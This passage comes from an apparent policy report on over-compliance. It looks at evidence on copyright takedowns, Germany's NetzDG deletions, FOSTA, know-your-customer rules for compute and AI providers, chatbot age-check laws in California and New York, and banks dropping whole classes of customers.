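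Urban and colleagues also checked the notices themselves, using a random sample of 1,826 requests from the 108 million that the public archive Lumen received between May and October 2013. Trained law students compared the work named in each request with the material it targeted. In 4.2% of cases the two did not match. One such request, sent on behalf of the singer Usher, targeted a film called *The House of Usher*. Altogether, 28.4% of the requests raised questions about their validity. 15.4% had problems with the legal requirements for a notice, such as not properly identifying the work or the material, and 7.3% concerned material that might count as fair use, which copyright law permits. The team looked separately at requests about Google's image search and found problems in 70.2%, but one person had sent more than half of those requests. Without that person, the figure was 36.8%.

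This study counted questionable requests, some of which may have been correct, and did not measure how many the services honored. According to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, Google acted on 97.5% of the requests it received. If that rate held for the sample, Google honored at least nine in ten of the questionable requests, even if every request it rejected was questionable. The reviewers may also have missed errors. In 26% of cases the targeted material was no longer online, so they could not see it and gave the request the benefit of the doubt.

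The sample is weak evidence about other companies, since 99.8% of the requests in the archive concerned Google's web search. A Nova Southeastern University blog post criticized the headlines about the study for this reason and noted that Google had helped fund the research. Urban and colleagues disclosed both facts and wrote that the funders had not reviewed the results before publication. More than two thirds of the sampled requests targeted sites for finding or sharing files, where much of the material probably infringed copyright. The study could not measure how much infringing material went unreported and stayed online.

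### Germany's hate speech law

Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required social networks to delete "obviously unlawful content" within 24 hours (Heldt, 2019, *Reading between the lines and the numbers*). It covered networks with at least two million registered users in Germany, according to a Council of Europe paper. Lukas Leuzinger, in an article on the website of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, puts the maximum fine at 50 million euros. The law punished systemic failures to remove illegal content, so a network did not risk that fine over a single post. This should have made networks less cautious than they would have been under a rule with a large penalty for every mistake.

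The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) monitored 60 of the largest political and media pages on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden, for two weeks in each country during June and July 2023. Of the almost 1.3 million comments recorded, 43,497 disappeared. Legal experts then judged whether samples of the deleted comments were illegal. The last column below multiplies the study's two percentages.

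| Platform and country | Share of comments deleted | Share of deleted comments that were legal | Legal comments deleted per 1,000 posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 6 |
| Facebook, France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 11 |
| Facebook, Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4 |
| YouTube, Germany | 11.46% | 98.9% | 113 |
| YouTube, France | 7.23% | 87.5% | 63 |
| YouTube, Sweden | 4.07% | 94.6% | 39 |

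The German figures could reflect over-removal under NetzDG, as The Future of Free Speech suggests, but the study cannot establish this. The researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment, and only deletions by the platform would be evidence of over-compliance. They also counted spam and incomprehensible comments as legal. A high share of legal comments among the deletions could even mean that the law was working, if it had discouraged people from posting illegal ones.

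Comparing countries doesn't show whether NetzDG led to the removal of legal comments either. On YouTube, German pages lost the most legal comments, but on Facebook, French pages lost almost twice as many as German pages. An earlier study of five Danish media pages on Facebook found that only 1.1% of the removed comments were illegal, about the same as on German YouTube, although Denmark was not subject to NetzDG.

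The platforms' own reports under Germany's NetzDG law offer some evidence against over-removal. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, found that platforms rejected a large majority of the complaints in their first reports, and Twitter acted on only about 11%. These numbers do not rule out over-removal, because they omit many deletions. The Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* explains that companies could avoid the risk of severe liability by removing posts under their own standards instead. Some of the rejected complaints may also have been unfounded, and the rejection rate alone does not show how many.

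The networks also left illegal material online. In February 2020 the Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns for stricter removal, reported to YouTube videos that it considered illegal. YouTube blocked or deleted only 35% of them, and sometimes removed one copy of a video while leaving an identical copy up. The group chose the videos itself, so the result does not show how YouTube treated complaints in general. But a company with inaccurate checks can easily remove too much lawful material and miss illegal material at the same time.

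### FOSTA and the market for sex

In April 2018 the United States enacted FOSTA, which made it a crime to run an online platform with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. An operator can go to prison for up to 25 years if the platform promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or if the operator recklessly disregards its contribution to sex trafficking. Prosecutors have to prove intent, which limits who can be convicted, but even a small risk of prison may outweigh a website's advertising income for the person who runs it.

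The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the results in *Sex Trafficking* (2021). It reviewed federal cases from 2014 to 2020 and 27 platforms, and interviewed officials. Many operators had closed or suspended their US services, others had moved abroad, and buyers and sellers had scattered across other sites, including social media. Similarly, in 2010, pressure from 17 state attorneys general led Craigslist to remove its adult section, and the trade moved to another site, Backpage.

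Prosecutors made little use of FOSTA. By March 2021 they had brought one case for the more serious offences, and no court had awarded damages or ordered compensation for victims under the relevant section. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was still new and that they had succeeded with charges such as money laundering. Gretta Goodwin, who was responsible for GAO's report, told the news site Filter that it might be too early to conclude that the law was of little use.

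Pushing platforms abroad also made policing harder. According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau became much less able to identify and find trafficking victims and their exploiters after Backpage closed. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, but some foreign sites did not. Formal requests through other governments could take months or years.

GAO could not say how much of this was due to FOSTA. Federal authorities had seized Backpage, the largest site in the market, on April 6, 2018, five days before the law took effect. GAO also did not try to count the lawful posts that platforms removed, so its report does not measure over-compliance directly.

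Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* reports that studies suggest the law probably put sex workers at greater risk. They lost sites they had used to advertise and communicate, and some had to work on the street in dangerous conditions. The seizure of Backpage makes it hard to attribute this to the law alone. If the law did contribute, this is an extreme example of a large v, because a website that earns a few dollars from an advertisement bears none of the danger created by removing it. Some supporters of the law might not count the benefits of selling sex, which is illegal in almost all of the United States, but even they would have to count an assault on someone who could no longer work indoors.

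### Counting the harm prevented

Supporters of stricter policing can reply that researchers find wrongful removals much more easily than harm that removals prevented. A lawyer can judge the text of a deleted comment, and its author may complain, but nobody can identify the person who would have been attacked if the comment had stayed up.

In a draft of *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2023) tried to measure that missing harm in Germany. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how outcomes change over time in groups that a law affects to different degrees, and found that refugee-related tweets by far-right users became 4% less toxic. In a later version (2024), they reported that anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% for each standard deviation in exposure to far-right social media. People also used the moderated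 platforms more.

This is the best evidence that NetzDG prevented harm, although it holds only if the groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. The increase in use also suggests that removing some posts can make a service more valuable to everyone else, a benefit that counting deletions doesn't measure. But discussion could have become less toxic because the networks deleted illegal abuse, harsh but lawful opinions, or both, so the result doesn't show that they removed the right posts. Müller and Schwarz (2025) defend moderation in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, but they accept that deletion may distort online debate and want the rules to be clear and narrow.

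A company can refuse mostly innocent people without refusing too much. In the earlier example, each member of a group had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 million of harm. Society would want the provider to refuse the whole group, even though about 9,999 of every 10,000 people refused would be innocent, because the expected harm is $1,000 per person and the service is worth only $500. Removing 9,999 innocent comments for every rude one would be much harder to justify, because leaving a rude comment online does so little damage. The share of mistakes reported in a study is therefore not enough to tell whether a company refuses too much.

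Some wrongful refusals are also hard to find. Urban and colleagues could check copyright requests because Google sent the requests to a public archive. When an AI provider refuses a prompt, often only the provider and the user have a record of the refusal, and someone who expects to be refused may never ask.

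## Checking who the user is

A new user of an AI service may give the provider only an email address and a payment card. That is enough for billing, but a provider that must exclude foreign nationals, children or the subsidiaries of a sanctioned company has to learn more about its users.

In a typical online identity check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and then takes a selfie. Software checks the document for signs of forgery, compares the two faces, and may have the user turn their head to show that the camera isn't pointing at a photograph. If the user passes, the provider knows that someone who looks like the person on an apparently genuine document was in front of the camera, but not who will use the account afterwards.

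| What the provider wants to know | Usual evidence | What this evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether this person already has an account | A phone number, or a comparison with existing users' documents or faces | Their age, and often their name |
| How old they are | A date of birth on a document, an estimate from their face, or an age stored on their phone | Their nationality |
| Which country they are a citizen of | A passport | Any second nationality, and whom they work for |
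| Who owns the company they work for | Company registers and the company's own statements | What its staff will do with the model |
| What they intend to do | Their stated purpose, their job and their past requests | Whether they are telling the truth |

A provider can learn one of these facts without the others. In April 2025, OpenAI said that organizations might have to verify themselves with a government ID to use some of its future models, and that each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. That limit makes it harder for one person to open many accounts, but doesn't show who owns the organization. A US driving licence gives a date of birth, but usually doesn't show whether the holder is a citizen, since foreign residents can get one.

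### Renters of computing power

The US government turned to the companies that rent out computing power before those that sell access to models. Its export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most powerful American AI chips, but not from renting them in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, had decided in 2009 that they did not cover providing computing power remotely. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

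*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed to deal with this by adopting customer checks like those used in banking. US cloud providers then had no duty to verify who was renting their advanced chips. Under the proposal, they would check customers who used more than a certain amount of computing power, keep records, report customers who matched the government's high-risk profiles, and refuse service to those the government considered a threat.

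The threshold would apply to the total operations a customer's chips performed, which cloud providers could calculate from billing records without looking at the customer's work. Egan and Heim wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly as training methods became more efficient. They also called for cloud providers to cooperate against evasion, since a customer could otherwise divide its work among several of them.

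They opposed a complete ban on Chinese access, arguing that American companies would lose customers while China concentrated on building its own computing capacity or found it elsewhere. Renting out computing power also leaves the United States with more control than selling chips does, because nobody can recall a chip after shipping it.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule along similar lines. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reports on AI training. This did not affect the legal basis for the identity checks, which rested on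 a separate order Trump had signed in 2021. But the government has since relied mainly on export controls.

Those controls brought back customer checks in another form. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that cloud providers were in some cases to ask whether a customer intended to export the model it trained, to avoid becoming accomplices to a violation. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it published conditions in the Federal Register for selling certain chips to China. The buyer must run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, which makes a buyer in China responsible for enforcing American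 restrictions on its own customers.

### The rule of November 2026

The rule now in force took effect on November 19, 2026. Its purpose, according to Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions on chips. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".)

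The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows the chips will go to a data center that directly or indirectly provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or whose ultimate parent company does. The bureau decides licence applications case by case.

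Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold.

This measure differs from the one Egan and Heim proposed, because TPP describes how fast the chips are, not how much work they do. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s for two years would stay below 12 million TPP, while one that rented 10,000 for a week would far exceed it. Yet the first company would have used about seven times as many chip-hours.

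Suppose that a data center in Norway wants to rent 2,000 H100s to a company registered in Singapore. That is well above the threshold, so the data center has several things to find out:

1. It has to establish where the company really has its headquarters, since a registration in Singapore may be little more than a postal address.
2. It has to follow the chain of ownership to the top. If the Singapore company belongs to a Dutch one that belongs to a group in Shanghai, the data center needs a licence.
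3. It has to ask whether the company will use the chips itself. If the company resells computing power, its own customers matter as well.
4. It may have to ask what the chips are for, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

The data center must also look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the listed countries, a wider search than the licensing test seems to require. A Beijing fund with 15% of the Singapore company would not normally be its parent, but the data center would still have to look for that stake. A US bank, by comparison, can usually ignore owners with less than 25%.

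Operators have to keep checking customers after the contract is signed. A data center that begins to serve a covered company after receiving its chips needs a licence at that point, so its operator would have to notice if a Chinese group bought a Singapore customer. Operators also have to add up computing power across "linked" data centers, which share resources and work as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

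A company gains little by not looking into its customers, because export law defines knowledge broadly. Knowledge includes being aware that something is very probably true, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided learning the facts.

Conditions for identity checks are about as good here as they get. The restriction depends on ownership, which leaves records, and few customers rent enough chips to reach the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s would cost more than $13 million a year. A data center can afford to have lawyers investigate a customer of that size, and has a strong reason not to refuse it by mistake. It might still turn away a small company with complicated ownership, because the investigation could cost more than the contract would earn.

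### Users of models

A provider with millions of subscribers at $20 a month cannot investigate each of them in this way. It can run an automated check on everyone, or check only accounts that look suspicious.

Anthropic took the more selective approach when it changed its privacy policy in 2026. From July 8, it could ask some users for a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie, and a template of their facial geometry, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). An outside company, Persona, does the checking. An Anthropic spokesperson said the checks applied only to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal.

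Checking only flagged accounts spares most users from having to show a document. In the earlier example of a provider with 10 million users, a safety check flagged about 100,000 of them, nearly all legitimate. If one legitimate user in ten could not or would not show a document, requiring one for every account would drive away about a million people, compared with about 10,000 if only flagged accounts were checked.

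But providers usually flag an account because they are unsure why the user is asking for something, and an ID does not show the user's reasons. If a user asks a series of questions about viruses, knowing that she is a 34-year-old called Maria does not explain why she asked them. It does give the provider someone to hold to account if she is lying, and perhaps a name to look up. Some providers also give vetted specialists access to abilities that they withhold from others, which requires evidence of a person's work as well as their identity.

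### Age checks in California and New York

Age is the one fact about users that several US states already require chatbot companies to consider. By July 2026, 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Two of the most detailed laws followed, with California's signed on September 10 and New York's on October 28.

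California's SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, covers companion chatbots. The term includes any chatbot that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, so the law probably applies to some general-purpose assistants (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets companies either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children.

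A company that chooses to determine ages starts with a signal from the user's device. Another California law requires operating systems to record a user's age when someone sets up an account, and to tell apps whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. If there is no usable signal, as when someone opens the chatbot in a web browser, the company must make a reasonable determination of its own. Proposed regulations would let it estimate age from a face, check a government ID, or use cryptography to confirm that a user is an adult without learning anything else about them. Asking for the user's age would not be enough.

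The two routes are not equally strict. California's operating-system law, as passed in 2025, relies on the age the account holder enters. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 when setting up a phone could therefore pass as an adult in the app, but would face a stricter check in the browser.

A company can avoid these checks by treating every user as a child, but adults then get a restricted service. The default settings for children turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and its push notifications, and limit use to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. The company may change these settings only if it has actual knowledge that the user is an adult. Limits on targeted advertising would also apply to everyone. A homework helper that people use for ten minutes might lose little under these rules, but a companion app whose subscribers pay for it to remember them would lose its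 main attraction. Adults who wanted the full service would then have to prove their age.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bases its age-check requirement on what the chatbot does. It lists features that a company may not offer to a user in the state until it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. They include encouraging self-harm, pretending to be human, flattering the user, presenting outputs as personal opinions, and using personal information from an earlier session. A company could also avoid age checks in New York by removing all of these features for everybody, though the law does not present this as an option, and it would be hard to do because the list is so broad. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it was unclear where ordinary conversation ended and prohibited behavior began.

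| | California SB 1119 | New York S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| When a company must check ages | When it offers a companion chatbot, unless it protects all users as children | Before it offers any of the listed features |
| Permitted methods | The device's age signal, or a reasonable determination if that fails | Methods that state rules approve. Until such rules apply, the company must offer at least two reasonable methods, one of which either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company |
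| Whether a company can rely on the age a user types in | Not under the proposed regulations, though the device's signal may rest on one | Only if the user says they are a minor |
| What parents can change | The default settings, including time limits | Nothing, as the law has no exception for parental consent |
| Who enforces it | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer harm or their parents | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation |
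| Start date | January 1, 2027, with most duties from July 1 | January 1, 2027 |

New York also requires companies to delete the information they collect for age checks immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it, and forbids them to use it for anything else.

Neither law requires companies to exclude minors, but California's exempts those that do from most of its other duties, such as risk assessments and independent audits. They still have to check ages and publish a description of how they do it. In New York, The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The Business Council lobbies for companies that would have to comply, but the theory of over-compliance gives its prediction some support. If most minors use a chatbot for free, a company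 loses little by turning them away and may avoid a $25,000 penalty.

### What identity checks cost

The most obvious harm is to people who have no documents. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people worldwide lack official proof of identity, although many of them have no internet access. Even in rich countries, the number of people shut out depends on what the provider needs to know. In 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice and its partners reported that about 9% of US citizens of voting age, or 21 million people, could not readily produce proof of citizenship. Many more people could show a driving licence, which proves age, so a provider that had to exclude foreigners would lose more citizens than one that only had to exclude children.

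Estimating age from a face requires no documents, but it misjudges some people close to the age limit. In a 2024 evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the best software was off by an average of 3.1 years on a large set of visa photos, down from 4.3 years in 2014. The table shows what an average error of 3.1 years would mean if the estimates followed a bell curve centered on the person's true age.

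| True age | Treated as a minor if the cutoff is an estimated age of 18 | Treated as a minor if the cutoff is an estimated age of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70% | 99% |
| 20 | 30% | 90% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 10% |

With a cutoff at an estimated age of 18, three in ten 16-year-olds would pass as adults. Raising the cutoff to 25 would stop almost all of them, but would also stop nine in ten 20-year-olds, who would have to show ID. Real errors also vary with camera quality and between groups of people, so some adults would have to prove their age much more often than others.

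Thieves can also steal the documents that providers collect. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that an attack on an outside customer support company might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The company had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. Anthropic's checks also use an outside company and serve appeals, so AI providers face a realistic risk of a similar attack. A duty to delete documents quickly, like New York's, limits how many a thief can take at once.

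People also lose their anonymity, even if no data leaks. Someone who wants to ask about an abusive partner, an addiction or their immigration status may not ask if the account carries their legal name. Cryptographic proofs can help with some restrictions. A proof of age can show the provider that a user is over 18 without revealing anything else, and a similar proof could in principle confirm nationality if governments issued suitable digital documents. These proofs cannot show what a user intends, so a provider that wants to judge someone's purpose will still tend to ask for their name, their employer and an explanation.

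### What a check can achieve against someone who wants to get in

The easiest way to defeat an identity check is to borrow the account or documents of someone who would pass it. A teenager may only need a parent's phone. A reseller can also hide its customers from the provider, even unintentionally. A check is therefore better evidence of who opened an account than of who is using it.

Defenders of identity checks can reply that even imperfect checks are useful because they make misuse more expensive. Suppose a new account costs a wrongdoer $1 without a check and $50 with one, because they have to borrow somebody's identity. A fraud ring that goes through 500 accounts a month would then pay $25,000 instead of $500, which might make the fraud unprofitable. Investigators could also question the 500 people whose identities were borrowed.

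The extra cost matters much less to someone who needs only one account. A person planning a mass killing would pay $50 without hesitation. Identity checks therefore work best against spam, fraud and other large-scale misuse, but the strongest argument for involving AI providers concerns rare attacks that a single user might prepare. Checks could still deter some attackers who fear the police will trace them, and delay others.

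Identity checks also make bans last longer. A banned user who needs only a new email address can return in minutes. A provider that checks identity can recognize the same passport or face, but only if it keeps some record of it. Thieves want such records, and privacy laws are meant to limit them. A provider can reduce the danger by storing a scrambled code derived from the passport number instead of the passport itself. It could then recognize the passport if the banned user tried it again, but it wouldn't recognize the user if they used a different document or borrowed a friend's.

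## De-risking: dropping whole classes of customers

A company that has to check its risky customers can avoid the work by refusing to serve them. Bankers call it de-risking when a company ends or refuses service to a whole class of customers instead of judging each one's risk. The US Treasury describes it as restricting business "indiscriminately with broad categories of clients", according to MSB Association's *AMLA Department of the Treasury's De-Risking Strategy* (2023), and considers it inconsistent with US anti-money-laundering rules, under which banks should match their scrutiny to each customer's risk.

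A bank is de-risking if it closes the accounts of every small importer that trades with a certain country, even if one of them turns out to be a launderer. Closing the coffee importer's account because the importer cannot explain a $45,000 payment is not de-risking, since the bank has judged one customer on evidence. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) likewise does not count closures as de-risking when they rest on credible evidence of suspicious or illegal activity.

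The distinction is not always clear in practice. GAO interviewed 19 banks along the US border with Mexico, and three generally closed an account automatically after filing a set number of suspicious activity reports on it, ranging from one to four. Some bankers told GAO that they had filed reports to avoid criticism from examiners, not because they found the activity suspicious. A bank that did both could close accounts over activity its own staff did not find suspicious.

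### When a check costs more than the customer earns

In the cutoff model, a company refuses customers whose risk is too high, but de-risking can happen even when the risk is tiny. Suppose a bank earns $50 a year from each of 10,000 small importers, and its regulator expects it to spend $200 a year checking each one. The bank would lose $150 a year on each importer, so it drops them all. It would do this whether ten of them were launderers or none, because an honest customer costs as much to check as a dishonest one.

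More generally, let c be the cost of a check. As before, m is what a customer earns the company, p the chance that the customer is a wrongdoer and L the penalty. With a check that never makes a mistake, the company has three options:

| Option | Expected profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Serve without checking | m − pL |
| Check, then serve those who pass | (1 − p)m − c |
| Refuse the whole class | 0 |

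When c is greater than m, checking loses money whatever p is. The company may still serve low-risk customers without a check, as long as pL is less than m. But if the law or an examiner requires a check for every customer in the class, the company loses that option, and the customers' actual risk no longer affects the decision.

This can waste a lot of value. If each account is worth a further $450 to the importer, serving one creates $500 of benefits and requires a check that costs $200. Dropping 10,000 importers therefore gives up $3 million a year in net benefits.

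The bank could charge each importer $150 more, though some would leave. If the check were needed only once, the bank could instead recover its $200 cost over four years at $50 a year, but that would favor established customers over new ones. Some costs depend more on the class of customer than on the number of customers in it. Money transmitters, for example, are companies that migrants often use to send money home. If a specialist who understands them costs $150,000 a year, the bank needs at least 3,000 such customers at $50 each to cover that cost. A small bank may therefore drop a line of business that a large one keeps.

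GAO found bankers who reasoned this way. One border bank had stopped serving money transmitters and similar businesses because it lacked the staff to review their compliance policies and visit their premises. Another had dropped wholesalers who sold used clothing for cash to buyers from Mexico because it could not tell where the cash came from. A third stayed out of a border town where it could have done a lot of business because the penalties for any failings there might have closed the whole bank.

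### How far banks have withdrawn

The longest data series on de-risking covers correspondent banks. If a bank in a small country has no branch in the United States, it can hold an account at an American bank, its correspondent, which makes payments there for it. The correspondent is responsible for its dealings with the foreign bank but knows little about the people whose money it moves.

In *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (2020), Rice and von Peter used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. For each pair of countries, they counted the banks that had sent or received at least one message. The total fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018, and the number of direct routes between countries fell from 10,800 to 9,800. Every region lost between 12% and 30% of its links, even though the value of payments rose.

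By 2020 the total decline had reached about 25%, according to WOCCU, a credit union body, citing figures from a committee at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The committee ended its yearly count with the 2022 data (BIS, *CPMI quantitative review of correspondent banking data*).

Most countries can still make and receive payments, but often less directly. Rice and von Peter used a separate set of banking data to examine nearly 46,000 pairs of countries and territories. At least 14% of the pairs had a direct link, and another 74% could route payments through a single intermediary country. Eight places could not receive payments through these routes, and four Pacific islands could not send them either. Remittance prices fell in most countries that lost correspondent banks, but every country where prices rose had also lost correspondent banks.

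De-risking can also hurt customers outside the banking industry. In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert and colleagues found that firms in emerging Europe exported less after a correspondent bank dropped their local bank, compared with firms at unaffected banks.

The World Bank surveyed regulators, banks and money transmitters in 2015. About half of the banking authorities that answered reported a decline in correspondent banking relationships, as did three quarters of the large international banks. Twenty-eight percent of the money transmitters said they could no longer get banking services. Companies that had lost accounts had more reason to answer, so these figures may overstate the problem.

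Losing those services can hurt a country like Somalia, which has depended on remittances for more than a quarter of its national income and has few banks that foreign banks will deal with. In 2013 the British bank Barclays told many money transmitters, including the largest Somali one, that it would close their accounts. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which had handled most transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of its Somali transmitters. The transmitters' customers were mostly migrants sending small sums to relatives, and these transfers earned the banks very little.

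GAO surveyed 406 US banks, including all 115 that operated near the Mexican border, with a weighted response rate of 46.5%. It estimated that 80% of the border banks had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. Much of this was a response to particular customers rather than de-risking. Among the banks that closed accounts, 93% did so partly because they had filed suspicious activity reports on the accounts, and 80% partly because customers had not adequately answered the bank's questions.

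The stronger evidence of de-risking comes from banks' answers when GAO asked why they limited or did not offer accounts for certain types of business. The most common answer, from 88% of border banks, was that the type of business fell outside the bank's risk tolerance, but 80% also said that such customers drew closer attention from regulators. One bank wanted to look good to its regulator and saw "very little reward" in serving money transmitters.

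These are shares of banks, not of customers, and few customers may have lost accounts. The 15 banks that provided figures for personal accounts at border branches closed 5,396 of these accounts in 2016, including 4,402 at one very large bank. For the very large banks that closed most of the accounts, closures were less than half a percent of all their accounts. The numbers also leave out people whom banks turned away and people who never applied.

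Two thirds of US charities that work abroad had trouble with financial services, according to a survey by the Charity & Security Network (2017). Transfers arrived late for 37%, a third faced higher fees, and 26% had to provide unusual extra documents. Far fewer lost access altogether. Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits* reports that banks closed the accounts of 6% and refused to open accounts for 10%. The network campaigns on the issue, and the Gates Foundation paid for the survey, according to Torbati's *Most U.S. aid groups working abroad hobbled by banking barriers* (2017).

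Delays can do as much damage as refusals when people need help quickly. One charity could not send immediate relief to Rohingya people in Myanmar, and two clinics for Syrian refugees closed because their funds did not arrive. Scott Paul of the aid organization Oxfam America blamed regulators for imposing "steep penalties for undercompliance but none for overcompliance".

### Rules or profits

Banks, their customers and governments disagree about why de-risking happens. The U.S. Treasury's De-risking Strategy (2023), which drew on consultations with more than three dozen organizations, concluded that profitability was the main factor. But the law firm Orrick (2023) points out that profitability here includes the cost of complying with anti-money-laundering rules. The Treasury also said the government had limited authority over banks' business decisions, according to Davis Polk's *Treasury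 Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*. Money Laundering News' *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation but Lists Steps that Treasury Can* (2023) criticizes the strategy's explanation of the causes.

In the example, the importers lose their accounts both because the check is expensive and because the bank earns little from them. Without the $200 check, the bank would earn $50 from each importer and keep them all. If it earned $250 from each, it would pay for the check and still keep them. So even if profitability is the main factor, we can't infer much about whether cheaper or more flexible checks would help.

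Surveys of banks have the same problem. Rice and von Peter cite one from 2017 in which about 40% of banks said they had ended correspondent relationships because of a change in business strategy. About a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, because of the required checks or for other economic reasons, and 22% mentioned compliance and reputation. A bank that leaves a country because its compliance costs have risen could truthfully give any of these answers.

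Comparing countries is somewhat more informative. Rice and von Peter found that countries the FATF had repeatedly designated as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents than other countries, after allowing for factors such as economic growth. Countries that experts considered corrupt also lost more, while fast-growing ones lost fewer. Years under US sanctions did not have the expected effect. Rice and von Peter call the analysis preliminary, and it cannot separate the effect of the FATF's designation from that of the weak controls that led to it, so banks might have left those countries even without the designation.

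GAO had a similar problem when it studied why banks closed branches. Counties where banks filed 200 suspicious activity reports per billion dollars of deposits were about 8 percentage points more likely to lose a branch the next year than counties where banks filed none. But the number of filings reflects both the burden of the rules and the amount of crime. The most urban counties were 22 percentage points more likely to lose a branch than the most rural, and younger and richer counties also lost more, which fits a shift to mobile banking. Six of ten border banks that discussed their closures with GAO said anti-money-laundering compliance had played no part.

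Few studies isolate the effect of regulation. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of national income when the FATF put a country on its "grey list" of places under closer monitoring. That suggests an official warning can have a large effect of its own. But capital inflows include foreign investment as well as banking, and the estimate does not show how many customers lost accounts. Rice and von Peter found that short periods on the grey list had little or no effect on correspondent links.

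Anti-money-laundering rules probably make it unprofitable for banks to serve some customers they would otherwise keep, especially small customers in risky places. Nobody knows how much of banks' overall withdrawal from customers is due to the rules.

### Reputation and politics

Banks also drop lawful customers because serving them looks bad. The OCC (2025), which supervises the largest US banks, examined the policies of nine of them and found that between 2020 and 2023 they had restricted services to entire industries, including coal mining, firearms, private prisons, tobacco and adult entertainment. One bank singled out sectors under "heightened media, activist, or political scrutiny". For digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, banks more often gave financial crime as the reason.

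The OCC did this review under a presidential order against "debanking", so it was looking for such cases, and its findings are preliminary. It also counted any policy that required senior staff to approve a customer as a restriction. But it quotes the banks' own documents, which show that banks also avoided whole industries for reasons other than cost and crime. A cheaper check would not help a coal company whose bank fears protesters, because the bank already knows who the company is and what it does.

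Governments can encourage this caution. Under Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the US Justice Department tried to keep fraudsters out of the payments system by pressuring their banks. Its subpoenas to banks cited a list of "high risk" merchants that another agency, the FDIC, had published in 2011. The list included payday lenders, gun dealers and pornography businesses, according to American Banker's *FDIC's role in Operation Choke Point inconsequential, watchdog finds*.

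Investigators disagreed about the FDIC's intentions. The House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation’s (FDIC) Involvement in ‘Operation Choke Point’* (2014) accused it of using the list to influence banks' decisions, and described officials discussing how to make sure banks "get the message". A year later, the FDIC's inspector general called the agency's role in the operation "inconsequential", but found that some officials had not always followed written policy when supervising banks with higher-risk customers (ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Role ‘Inconsequential’ to Operation Choke Point* (2015)).

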